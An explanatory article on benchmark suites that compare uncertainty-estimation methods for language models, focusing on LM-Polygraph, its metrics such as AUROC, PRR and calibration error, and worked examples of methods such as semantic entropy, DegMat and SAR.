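# Benchmark suites that compare uncertainty methods for language models

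## What the suites compare and how they keep score

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false sentences as fluently as true ones. An uncertainty method, or estimator, gives a model's output a score that should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. Researchers have published dozens of these methods, but for years most teams chose their own questions, models and grading rules to test them, so the results couldn't be compared. A benchmark suite is software that runs many uncertainty methods on the same models and datasets, then ranks them by how well their scores identify wrong answers. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) used the suite LM-Polygraph to compare about thirty methods across eleven tasks in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*.

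### Why anyone wants the number

A model's stated confidence is often unreliable. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. The model answers without hedging and, when asked about its confidence, says it is "100% confident", but the answer fails a fact-check.

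With a better uncertainty score, a system could decline to answer or pass the case to a person, which matters most where errors have serious consequences, as in medicine. In a long text, it could flag the individual claims most likely to be false. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that a system could revise an answer that the supplied documents may not support, ask the user to clarify a vague question, or recheck a chain of reasoning. A fact-checking tool can catch some of the same errors, but it needs an outside source of knowledge, and such sources have gaps. Most uncertainty methods need only the model itself, sometimes along with a small helper model that compares meanings.

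A hospital that has staff to review one answer in ten needs only an uncertainty score that ranks the worst answers first. A user who reads "80% likely to be correct" needs about 80% of the answers with that label to be correct. A method can be good at ranking answers and useless at estimating these probabilities, or the reverse, so suites report more than one measure.

### Why text is harder than classification

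A classifier that sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture" has a fixed list of answers and one probability for each. One minus the probability of the label it picked is an obvious first measure of uncertainty. A language model has no such list. At each step it computes a new probability distribution over its whole vocabulary, picks a token, and takes that token into account at the next step. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $L$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product:

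$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens already written. One minus this product is the uncertainty score known as maximum sequence probability (MSP), the simplest baseline in the suites. The product shrinks as the answer grows. Five tokens with probability 0.98 each give 0.90, and fifty such tokens give 0.36, although the model was no less sure at any single step.

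Differences in wording cause further problems. Liang and colleagues point out that "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer in different tokens. If a model gives one of them probability 0.5 and the other 0.4, MSP gives an uncertainty of 0.5, even though the model has put 0.9 on a single meaning. A model can also be uncertain about what to mention. Asked for a fact about Paris, it may split its probability between the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower, which has no bearing on whether the sentence it writes is true. Long answers also mix true and false claims, so one number for the whole text may be too coarse. Because each token depends on the ones before it, an early error can also cause errors in later sentences.

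A dataset can label a photograph "cat", but no dataset records how uncertain a model should have been, so uncertainty scores can't be checked directly. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2021 paper on classifiers, instead judged them by whether they led to better decisions. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most current methods only measure how consistent a model is with itself. They also say that evaluators use correctness as a stand-in for "true uncertainty" because nobody can observe it.

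Errors are a reasonable stand-in for uncertainty, but the two can differ. A model can be confident and wrong, as when it repeats a popular misconception, or uncertain without being wrong, as when a question is ambiguous. The difference mattered in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), where small classifiers that read a model's internal activations could separate right from wrong answers when trained on correctness labels. They could not when trained to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. A suite's rankings therefore reflect how well methods detect errors, and a method that faithfully tracked the model's uncertainty could still rank low.

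Liang and colleagues split every such evaluation into a target, a criterion and a metric. The target is what a method's score should predict, usually correctness, though it could also be faithfulness to a supplied document. The criterion determines whether an answer meets the target, and the metric summarizes how well the scores track those results. Most papers share the target but differ a good deal in their criterion and metric.

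### Four families of methods

Token-probability methods use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. They include MSP and perplexity. Perplexity averages over the tokens so that long answers are not rated more uncertain just because of their length. More elaborate methods try to exclude harmless kinds of uncertainty. For example, claim-conditioned probability (CCP) counts only the alternative tokens that would have changed the meaning of a claim. Token-probability methods need one answer and very little extra computation.

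Sample diversity methods ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers differ, on the assumption that consistent answers are more likely to be correct. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring the spread, so different wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement. DegMat averages the dissimilarity between each pair of answers. Shifting attention to relevance (SAR) combines sampling with token probabilities and gives more weight to the tokens and answers that matter most for meaning. All of these methods can miss errors that the model repeats. If all ten sampled answers name the same wrong city, the measured uncertainty is near zero.

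Density-based methods measure how far the model's internal representation of an input or answer, a long list of numbers, lies from the representations of training examples. An input unlike any of those examples gets a high score. This suits the methods to detecting unfamiliar material, which is different from detecting wrong answers to familiar kinds of questions.

Self-assessment methods ask the model to judge its own answer. P(True) shows the model its answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability the model gives to "true". Verbalized methods ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Vashurin and colleagues call this family reflexive. They note that in the paper that introduced P(True), it did better than MSP on models with at least 70 billion parameters, which are much larger than most of the models in the suites.

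| Family | What it reads | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability | Probabilities of the answer's own tokens | White-box | Almost none |
| Sample diversity | Differences among several sampled answers | Black-box, or white-box for versions that use probabilities | Several more generations, then comparisons between them |
| Density-based | Distance from training examples in the internal representation | White-box | Almost none, after a one-off fit to training examples |
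| Self-assessment | The model's verdict on its own answer | Either | None, or one more call |

White-box methods need the model's token probabilities or internal states. Black-box methods need only the text it generates, so they also work on commercial models available only through an online service. Some services return token probabilities but not internal states, a setting that Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) call gray-box in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

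The ratings in the cost column aren't directly comparable, because papers use different scales. Vashurin and colleagues rate repeated sampling as high cost. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rates it medium and keeps "high" for methods that train or fine-tune a model. A method that draws ten extra answers needs about eleven times as much compute for generation. It may then have to compare every answer with every other, usually with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies another. Because implication has a direction, ten answers need ninety comparisons, two for each pair.

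Ensemble methods train several copies of a model and measure how much they disagree. Vashurin and colleagues call this a very strong baseline for classification, but few teams can train and store several copies of a large language model. Supervised methods need labelled answers to train a small detector. Kang and colleagues include some supervised methods, which tend to score well on question answering.

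Different families of uncertainty methods flag different answers as doubtful, and so can two methods from the same family. Chen and colleagues ran three methods with a 32-billion-parameter model on QASC, a set of science questions: semantic entropy, P(True), and EigV, a black-box method that estimates how many distinct meanings the sampled answers contain. They then compared the 10 percent of questions that each method marked as most uncertain. Semantic entropy and EigV are both sample diversity methods, yet their lists shared only about 24 percent of their questions. The lists from semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected from two random lists. (Chen and colleagues report these overlaps as Jaccard similarities of 0.134 and 0.080, which are the shared items divided by all items on either list.) A developer's choice of method therefore changes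 which answers get a second look.

### What a suite does, step by step

The builder of a suite chooses datasets and models, and each pair of one dataset and one model forms a panel. The suite compares all the methods on every panel. The tasks vary between suites. LM-Polygraph's main comparison uses question answering, translation and summarisation, with at most 2,000 test items from most datasets. Ou and colleagues use trivia questions, school mathematics problems and 164 Python programming exercises.

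The model then answers every item. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which tests models on writing calls to software functions, uses a typical setup. It grades only the greedy answer, which the model writes by taking the most likely token at every step. For the sample diversity methods, the model also writes ten answers at temperature 1, which lets it sometimes pick less likely tokens, and the methods use these samples as evidence about the greedy answer.

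Each method then turns its evidence into a score, but the scales differ. MSP lies between 0 and 1, an entropy can be any positive number, and a distance in a model's internal space may run into the thousands. Raw scores from different methods cannot be compared, so the main measures in the suites use only how each method ranks the answers.

The suite then uses a rule called the correctness function to label each answer right or wrong, or to give it a grade. For multiple-choice questions or arithmetic, the rule can be an exact match with the reference answer. For free text, the older choice is word overlap, with measures such as ROUGE-L. Overlap takes little compute, but it can miss small words that change the meaning. For example, "Aspirin is safe in this case" and "Aspirin is not safe in this case" share nearly all their words. Newer suites therefore use a model as the correctness function.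 Some use a specialised model such as AlignScore, which checks whether one text supports another, and some use an LLM judge, a general language model with written instructions. Under the instructions in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), the judge should accept any valid answer with the same meaning as the reference, and also one that is more or less specific, as long as it still answers the question.

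For long texts, a suite can grade individual claims instead of whole answers. Vashurin and colleagues have models write biographies, extract the claims, and use GPT-4 to label each one as supported or unsupported. Grading by claim rules out methods that measure sample diversity, because ten sampled biographies of the same person may not mention the same facts.

Suites score uncertainty methods against labels produced by a correctness function, which makes mistakes. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that these mistakes can change which method ranks first.

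Finally, a suite reduces each panel's scores and labels to one number per method and combines the panels into a ranking. Vashurin and colleagues average one measure over the datasets. Ou and colleagues average over seven measures and four small models, then rank. A method can have the best average without coming first on any single panel, so the panel results are usually more useful than the overall ranking to a reader with a specific task.

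### AUROC and PRR on five answers

AUROC (the name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(U_{\text{wrong}} > U_{\text{right}})$$

with ties counting as half. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the same quantity in terms of confidence, with the signs reversed. A score that carries no information gets 0.5, and perfect separation gets 1. To compute it, take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and count how often the wrong one looks more uncertain. The measure needs labels that are strictly right or wrong. If the correctness function gives grades, as it does for translations, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that authors have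 chosen theirs quite arbitrarily.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) starts from a use instead of from pairs. Discard the most uncertain answer, then the next most uncertain, and so on, and watch the average quality of the answers that remain. If the scores are any good, quality rises. Let $q_i$ be the quality of the $i$-th most certain of $n$ answers. The average quality over all retention levels is

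$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i$$

and PRR compares this with what random discarding and perfect discarding would achieve:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

The oracle is an imaginary method that ranks the answers perfectly by quality. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. PRR works with both grades and right-or-wrong labels, and it requires no cut-off.

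In this example, three methods each rank the same five answers, three right (1) and two wrong (0), from most to least certain. Each middle column shows the share of right answers among those kept.

| Method | Order | Keep 1 | Keep 2 | Keep 3 | Keep 4 | Keep 5 | Average | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,1,0,1,0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.803 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
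| B | 0,1,1,1,0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.503 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| C | 1,0,0,1,1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.587 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Oracle | 1,1,1,0,0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.870 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | any | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

There are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Method A orders five of them correctly, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. Its PRR is (0.803 − 0.600) / (0.870 − 0.600), or 0.75. A ranks first on both measures.

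AUROC and PRR rank B and C differently. B scores higher on AUROC because it puts three pairs in the correct order and C only two. C scores much higher on PRR because B's most certain answer is wrong, and that answer stays in the pool at every retention level, even when only one answer remains. The most certain of five answers carries about 46 percent of the weight in PRR's average, and the others carry about 26, 16, 9 and 4 percent, in order of decreasing certainty. AUROC weights all pairs equally, so putting a right answer and a wrong one in the wrong order subtracts one sixth from the score here, wherever in the list it happens. PRR's uneven weighting persists in larger samples. Among 1,000 answers, the most certain one weighs about eleven times as much as one in the middle.

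Neither ranking of B and C is wrong, because C works better for a system that acts only on its most certain answer, while B works better for one that keeps three or four of the five. For someone who knows in advance what share of answers they can discard, the quality of the answers kept at that share is more useful than either summary number.

The same reversal appears in real results. Kang and colleagues tested methods on 1,000 trivia questions with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. One method, Self-Detection, rephrases the question several times and checks whether the answers agree. It had a higher AUROC than MARS, a token-probability method (0.780 against 0.763), but a lower PRR (0.590 against 0.635).

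PRR also has two versions, which treat rejected answers differently. One discards them and measures error on the remaining answers, so random rejection gives a flat line. The other assumes a human replaces each rejected answer with a correct one and measures error over the whole set, so random rejection gives a line that falls steadily to zero. Malinin and Gales (2020) used the second version for speech recognition and translation in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) still uses the falling line.

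With right-or-wrong labels, the replacement version gives A, B and C scores of 0.67, 0.00 and −0.33, which is exactly 2 × AUROC − 1. The match holds for any ranking because each time the human takes over a right answer before a wrong one, an error stays in the list one step longer, which adds the same amount to the area wherever it happens. The replacement version therefore always agrees with AUROC on such labels, and the disagreement over B and C comes entirely from discarding answers instead of correcting them. LM-Polygraph uses the discarding version. A PRR from a paper that discards answers should not go in the same table as one from a paper that replaces them.

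### Calibration

AUROC and PRR ignore the size of the scores. Divide all of a method's confidences by ten and neither measure moves. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, and the usual measure of it is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, say 0.9 to 1.0, 0.8 to 0.9 and so on. In each bin compare the average confidence with the share of right answers, then average the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

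$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of those answers that are correct, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. The best possible score is zero.

Suppose method A attached the confidences 0.99, 0.95, 0.91, 0.59 and 0.51 to its five answers. The top bin holds three answers with an average confidence of 0.95. Two of them are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.28. The bin from 0.5 to 0.6 holds two answers with an average confidence of 0.55. One of them is right, so the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.19. Dividing the confidences by ten raises the ECE to 0.52 but leaves AUROC at 0.83 and PRR at 0.75.

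Conversely, a method that reports a confidence of 0.6 for all five answers has an ECE of zero, because 60 percent of them are right, but it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Ou and colleagues report a real case that partly resembles this. On trivia questions with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, Eccentricity, a black-box sample diversity method, was the worst of sixteen methods at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.37, but it had the best (lowest) ECE, at 0.41.

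Most uncertainty scores are not probabilities, so someone has to convert them before measuring calibration, usually by fitting a curve on held-out questions with known answers. A calibration figure therefore depends on both the method and the conversion. A conversion that never reverses the order of two answers and creates no ties does not change AUROC or PRR. Vashurin and colleagues use a measure related to ECE, the mean squared error between the converted confidence and the quality of the answer. It is harder to score well on this measure with a constant confidence. The method that always reports 0.6 scores 0.24 on the five answers, while confidences of 1 for the right ones and 0 for the wrong ones would score zero.

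## How LM-Polygraph is built and how it has grown

*LM-Polygraph* (Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues, 2023) gathered 19 uncertainty methods from separate papers into one Python library, so they could all run on the same model in the same way. The library is named after the lie detector because both use hidden signals to show when not to trust the speaker.

### From 19 methods to 38

The library's basic function takes a model, a method and a question, and returns the model's answer with a score. In one example from the 2023 paper, BLOOMz, an open model with three billion parameters, answered "Who is George Bush?" with "President of the United States". The method, pointwise mutual information, compares the answer's probability with and without the question. It gave a score of −6.86, which is not enough on its own to tell whether the answer is doubtful.

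The 2023 release also included a chat page that showed a confidence score with each reply. Users could choose a method and an open model with up to 13 billion parameters. With their own access key, they could also get scores for ChatGPT and GPT-4, but only from black-box methods. The project no longer supports the page, which LM-Polygraph's README marks as obsolete.

In a small first benchmark, Fadeeva and colleagues ran two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, on six datasets, two each for translation, summarisation and question answering. They graded answers with ROUGE-L and with BERTScore, which compares a language model's representations of the words in two texts.

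The larger comparison by Vashurin and colleagues came out as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in March 2025. It lists 29 methods, 19 white-box and 10 black-box. It drops the two ensemble entries from 2023 and adds twelve new ones, including CCP, SAR and several ways of asking a model to state its confidence. Some of the new black-box methods approximate white-box ones. For example, LabelProb approximates MSP for services that return only text, by replacing the model's own probability for an answer with the share of samples that match it word for word. The journal version also added fact-checking of single claims in four languages and a way to turn raw scores into readable confidences.

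The README for version 0.5.0 lists 38 methods. Eleven of them are newer than the journal list, and it again lists the ensemble methods. Four methods from the journal list no longer appear in the README, among them LabelProb, although LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.estimators package* still includes a LabelProb module.

Five of the eleven new methods work from a single answer. Four of these, Attention Score, Focus, CSL (contextualized sequence likelihood) and RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), use attention weights, the numbers inside a model that set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The README rates RAUQ's compute needs as low, the same as MSP's, and those of the other six new methods as high. One of those six, CoCoA, combines the model's confidence in its answer with how well the answer agrees with the samples.

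The suite's developers also invented some of the methods it compares. Fadeeva is first author of the CCP paper, Vashurin is first author of the CoCoA paper, and Vazhentsev, who co-authored the journal article, is first author of the RAUQ paper. The team publishes its code under an open licence, so outsiders can check how it implemented its competitors' methods.

The project has also changed how it classifies some methods. The journal article lists TokenSAR, one of SAR's two components, as a low-compute method and groups it with the token-probability methods. The README lists it as high-compute and groups it with the sample diversity methods. CCP moved between the same two groups but is still listed as low-compute. Whether one family beats another therefore depends partly on which version of the list the reader uses.

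### How a benchmark run works

LM-Polygraph's *Library design* describes three kinds of component. Model wrappers give the rest of the code one standard way to run different models, whether on the user's own machine or behind an online service. Stat calculators do the heavy work of running the language model and the smaller helper models. Estimators, usually one for each method, turn the stored results into scores and need little computation. A manager program connects them, and a run goes as follows:

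1. Each method declares which quantities it needs. The manager collects these requests and puts the calculators in order, so that it draws the samples before it compares them.
2. The language model answers a batch of questions. LM-Polygraph's source code for greedy_probs stores the text of each answer, the scores for the whole vocabulary at every token, the ten likeliest tokens at each position, and the attention weights. It can also store hidden states, the internal representations that density-based methods need, but this is off by default.
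3. The model answers each question again with random sampling, ten times by default according to LM-Polygraph's documentation of its stat_calculators package.
4. A helper model compares the sampled answers with each other and fills in a similarity matrix, with one entry for each ordered pair.
5. Every estimator receives the same stored quantities and returns its scores.
6. The correctness functions grade the answers. After the last batch, the manager computes PRR or another measure for every combination of method and correctness function.

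Sharing sampled answers between methods saves a lot of computation. Twelve of the 29 methods in the journal list use sampled answers. If each drew its own ten, the language model would write 120 samples per question instead of ten. LM-Polygraph's code for the semantic matrix also skips duplicates. If four samples contain only two distinct texts, the helper model makes four comparisons instead of sixteen. Ten distinct samples need 100 comparisons because the code also compares each text with itself.

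Sharing also makes the comparison fairer. Semantic entropy and DegMat use the same ten samples to score the same answer, and both scores are compared with the same grade, so neither method can do better because of luckier samples. The manager can save every score and grade to a file, which another researcher can use to compute a different measure without running the model again.

The drawback is that the methods also share errors. If ten samples happen to agree on a question where the model's answers usually vary, all twelve sampling methods rely on the same misleading agreement. Their results on a panel are therefore not twelve independent pieces of evidence for sampling.

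The similarity model has a similar effect. Semantic entropy, DegMat and several other methods use the same natural language inference model, a version of DeBERTa, to determine whether two answers mean the same thing. It receives only the two answers, not the question. If the question is whether a minister resigned, a language model might generate "Yes" in one sample and "She did" in another, and the DeBERTa model has to compare them without that context. Its errors make every method that depends on it perform worse, so the token-probability methods look better by comparison.

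Some methods need separate models or prompts. SAR uses a different similarity model, a version of RoBERTa that rates how close two sentences are in meaning. Verbalized methods use their own prompts to ask for an answer and a confidence, while the other black-box methods use a general prompt. When Vashurin and colleagues compare the two groups, they may therefore be scoring different answers to the same question.

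The manager's handling of errors can also affect the results. According to LM-Polygraph's source code, the manager by default drops a method from the whole run if it crashes on any batch. If a method returns an undefined score for an answer, the manager logs a warning and replaces the score with minus ten million, which ranks that answer among the most certain. A method that often returns undefined scores for bad answers would therefore get a lower PRR, even if its other scores were good.

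### Four methods that use one answer

In the following example, a model answers a question with "Paris". It gives "Paris" probability 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.2, and each name is a single token.

MSP is one minus the probability of the whole answer, so it is 0.30 here.

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced CCP to remove two harmless kinds of uncertainty from this number: which claim to make next, and how to word it. At each position $j$ the method takes the ten likeliest tokens, and a natural language inference model compares each alternative with the token that the model actually wrote. The alternatives fall into three groups: those that agree with the written token ($E_j$, which also includes the written token), those that contradict it ($C_j$), and neutral ones, which CCP ignores. The score for the answer is

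$$U_{\text{CCP}} = 1 - \prod_{j} \frac{\sum_{k \in E_j} p_k}{\sum_{k \in E_j} p_k + \sum_{k \in C_j} p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of alternative $k$. If "Lyon" contradicts "Paris" and "the", with probability 0.05, is neutral, the fraction is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 0.78, and the uncertainty is 0.22. LM-Polygraph's source code for claim-conditioned probability returns the negative of the product instead of one minus the product, which ranks the answers in the same order.

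When CCP scores a whole answer, LM-Polygraph's source code for greedy_alternatives_nli gives the helper model only the two alternatives, without punctuation or the rest of the sentence. When CCP scores a single claim, the helper model gets the claim up to the token being checked, once with each alternative. Each token needs about 20 comparisons, so a 30-token answer needs roughly 600. The journal article still rates CCP as needing little computation, and the language model does run only once, but the helper model adds substantial computation.

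P(True) runs the language model a second time to judge whether its own answer is true. The uncertainty is one minus the probability that the reply's first token is "True". Fadeeva and colleagues note that the second run is usually faster than the first but still takes considerable time. For services that return only text, the library repeats the query several times and uses the share of "True" replies as the probability. Ten queries can give only eleven scores, so many answers tie.

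The Mahalanobis distance uses the model's hidden states. The code averages the last hidden state of the model over the tokens of the answer, which gives one long vector $h$. It computes the same kind of vector for a set of training examples, then finds their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. The score is

$$U_{\text{MD}} = (h - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

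Dividing by the spread makes the same distance count for more in a direction where the examples hardly vary. Suppose the vectors had two coordinates, with variance 1 in the first and 100 in the second. An answer three units from the average would score 9 if it differed along the first coordinate and 0.09 if it differed along the second.

Vashurin and colleagues set aside 1,000 items from the training part of each benchmark dataset instead of using the language model's original training data, which few developers release. The method therefore measures how unusual an answer is for that benchmark dataset.

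### Three methods that use the samples

Suppose the same model answers "Paris" in three samples and "Lyon" in a fourth. Assume the helper models give identical answers a similarity of 1 and different answers a similarity of 0.

Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so this example has a group of three and a group of one. With $K$ samples in groups $C_1, \dots, C_M$, the score is

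$$U_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|C_m|}{K} \log \hat{P}_m$$

where $|C_m|$ is the size of group $m$ and $\hat{P}_m$ is its probability. One way to estimate that probability is from the group's size: 3/4 for Paris and 1/4 for Lyon. The entropy is then −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or 0.56 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

That version is an option in LM-Polygraph's source code for semantic entropy. The default instead adds up the probabilities that the language model gave to the samples in each group, including repeats. Three draws of "Paris" contribute 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, which is too large to be a probability. The score is then −(0.75 ln 2.1 + 0.25 ln 0.2) = −0.15, although a true entropy can't be negative. A third option counts each distinct text once and gives 0.67.

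All three scores rise when the samples disagree, but they can rank questions differently. The default uses the probabilities of whole answers, which shrink as answers get longer, so like MSP it tends to rate long answers as more uncertain. The version that uses group sizes does not have this problem and works without token probabilities.

DegMat skips the grouping step and works directly from the similarity matrix. LM-Polygraph's source code for DegMat averages the two directions of each comparison, adds up all the similarities, and computes

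$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} S_{ij}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between samples $i$ and $j$. Each "Paris" matches three samples, counting itself, and "Lyon" matches only itself. The similarities add up to 10 out of a possible 16, so the score is 1 − 10/16 = 0.375.

Because DegMat's sum includes each answer's similarity to itself, four completely different answers score 0.75 instead of 1, and ten score 0.90. This doesn't affect a ranking in which every question has the same number of samples. But a score from four samples isn't comparable with one from ten, and a cut-off set with one number of samples shouldn't be used with another.

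SAR has two stages. The first weights each token in a sample by its relevance. The code removes the token and uses the RoBERTa model to measure how much the meaning of the question and answer changes. The larger the change, the more weight the token gets, so in "The city is Paris", "Paris" gets much more weight than "The". The weights add up to one. The code uses them to average the tokens' negative log-probabilities, then converts that average into a new probability for the sample, $P' = \exp(-\text{weighted average})$.

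The second stage raises a sample's probability if other samples resemble it. In the formula, $S_{jk}$ is now the RoBERTa model's similarity between samples $j$ and $k$, and $t$ is a constant:

$$U_{\text{SAR}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log \Big( P'_j + \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k \neq j} S_{jk}\, P'_k \Big)$$

LM-Polygraph's source code for SAR sets $t$ to 0.001, which multiplies the support from other samples by 1,000. With one-token answers, $P'$ equals the original probability. Each "Paris" therefore scores 0.7 + 1,000 × 1.4 = 1,400.7, while "Lyon" stays at 0.2. The average of the negative logarithms is −5.03.

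The table compares these results with the scores for four samples that all say "Paris". It also includes two scores related to DegMat. One is the number of meaning groups, and the other, EigV, estimates that number from the similarity matrix.

| Method | Three "Paris", one "Lyon" | Four "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Number of meaning groups | 2 | 1 |
| EigV | 2 | 1 |
| Semantic entropy, from group sizes | 0.56 | 0 |
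| Semantic entropy, library default | −0.15 | −1.03 |
| Semantic entropy, distinct texts only | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| DegMat | 0.375 | 0 |
| SAR | −5.03 | −7.65 |

Every method that uses samples gives a higher score when one sample disagrees. MSP doesn't change, because it looks only at the original answer.

In practice, no similarity model gives two different cities a score of exactly 0. If it gave "Paris" and "Lyon" 0.1, DegMat would fall slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34. SAR would fall from −5.03 to −6.78, about two-thirds of the way to its value for complete agreement. SAR is much more sensitive than DegMat to how a similarity model scores wrong answers of the same type, because the factor of 1,000 gives "Lyon" a lot of support even when the resemblance is weak.

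### Turning scores into confidence

Users can't easily interpret a raw score such as −5.03, so Vashurin and colleagues compare four ways of converting raw scores into a confidence between 0 and 1. All four need a calibration set of answers the model has already given. The benchmark builds this set from items it reserved from the training data.

Linear scaling reverses and rescales the scores so that the most certain answer in the calibration set gets 1 and the least certain gets 0. New scores outside the calibration range get 0 or 1. A single extreme score can squeeze the others into a narrow range. If the calibration scores are 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, the first three all get confidences above 0.99.

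Quantile scaling gives each answer a confidence equal to the share of calibration answers that looked more uncertain. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 looks more certain than 90 percent of the calibration set, but it doesn't necessarily have a 90 percent chance of being right. Mistral 7B solved 38 percent of the suite's school mathematics problems, but quantile scaling fitted to those problems would give its answers an average confidence of about 0.5.

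The other two methods, which Vashurin and colleagues call performance-calibrated confidence, also use the grades of the calibration answers. The binned version sorts the calibration answers into intervals by uncertainty, and a new answer's confidence is the average quality of the answers in its interval. The isotonic version fits a curve to the same data and requires confidence to fall whenever uncertainty rises.

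The difference shows up when the calibration data are uneven. In this example, each uncertainty level had the same number of answers, and answers with an uncertainty of 3 happened to be better on average than those with 2.

| Uncertainty | Average quality | Binned | Ordinary isotonic | Centered isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
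| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The binned method copies the averages, so it gives answers at level 3 more confidence than those at level 2, which reverses their order. Ordinary isotonic regression merges the two out-of-order levels and gives both 0.6, creating ties that can also change AUROC and PRR. The suite uses centered isotonic regression, which places the merged value of 0.6 at the midpoint, 2.5, and joins the points with straight lines. Confidence then falls at every step, so the answers keep their original order and the ranking measures stay the same. However, this method fits levels 2 and 3 less closely than the binned method does.

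Vashurin and colleagues measured the squared error between each confidence and the answer's AlignScore grade. The binned and isotonic methods had clearly lower error than linear and quantile scaling for almost all the uncertainty methods. This is expected, since only the binned and isotonic methods use the grades.

Vashurin and colleagues also checked whether conversion changed PRR. Isotonic regression changed it by at most 0.001 for 22 of the 23 methods and variants they list, and lowered it by 0.031 for the other, a version of Eccentricity. Binning had much larger effects, lowering PRR by 0.375 for the number of meaning groups and raising it by 0.784 for P(True). The raw P(True) scores were often worse than chance on the suite's small models, and a method that learns from grades can reverse a backwards ranking, so the large gain reflects how bad the raw scores were more than the quality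 of binning. They recommend the isotonic version.

The calibration result is limited because the team fitted one conversion to all the datasets together, and average quality differs greatly between them. With Stable LM 2 12B, the average AlignScore was 0.03 for news summaries and 0.85 for translations from French. An uncertainty score that was always high for summaries and low for translations could therefore get a low squared error without separating good summaries from bad ones. A developer with a single task needs graded answers from that task to fit a conversion and check its error.

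### Access and default settings

Nine of the 38 methods in the current list work from text alone. The other 29 need token probabilities, attention weights, hidden states or several trained models, so many of them can't be used with most commercial services.

The library now offers a partial workaround. If a service returns token probabilities, users can turn on support for them and run methods such as perplexity on models such as GPT-4o. Methods that need hidden states or attention weights still don't work with such a service. They can also be unavailable for open models run with vLLM, a popular program for running models quickly, because it doesn't expose a model's internal states. The journal article reports results for its white-box methods on two open models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters.

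Some of the suite's other settings also change the models' answers. Vashurin and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt for trivia, multiple-choice and mathematics questions, and none for summaries and translations. They capped answer length so that 99 percent of the reference answers in the training data would fit. In the code, the manager's default cap is 100 tokens, and the model can't write line breaks unless the user allows them. If a cap cuts off a mathematics solution before its last line, an answer that would have been right is marked wrong, which affects the scores of every method.

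Users can change these settings in a configuration file, so "DegMat, from LM-Polygraph" does not fully identify a method. DegMat has three versions, which differ only in how they measure the similarity of two answers: whether one implies the other (the default), whether they avoid contradicting each other, or the share of words they have in common. On the longest answers in the journal comparison, which had more than 210 characters, the three versions had PRRs of 0.63, 0.20 and 0.55, respectively.

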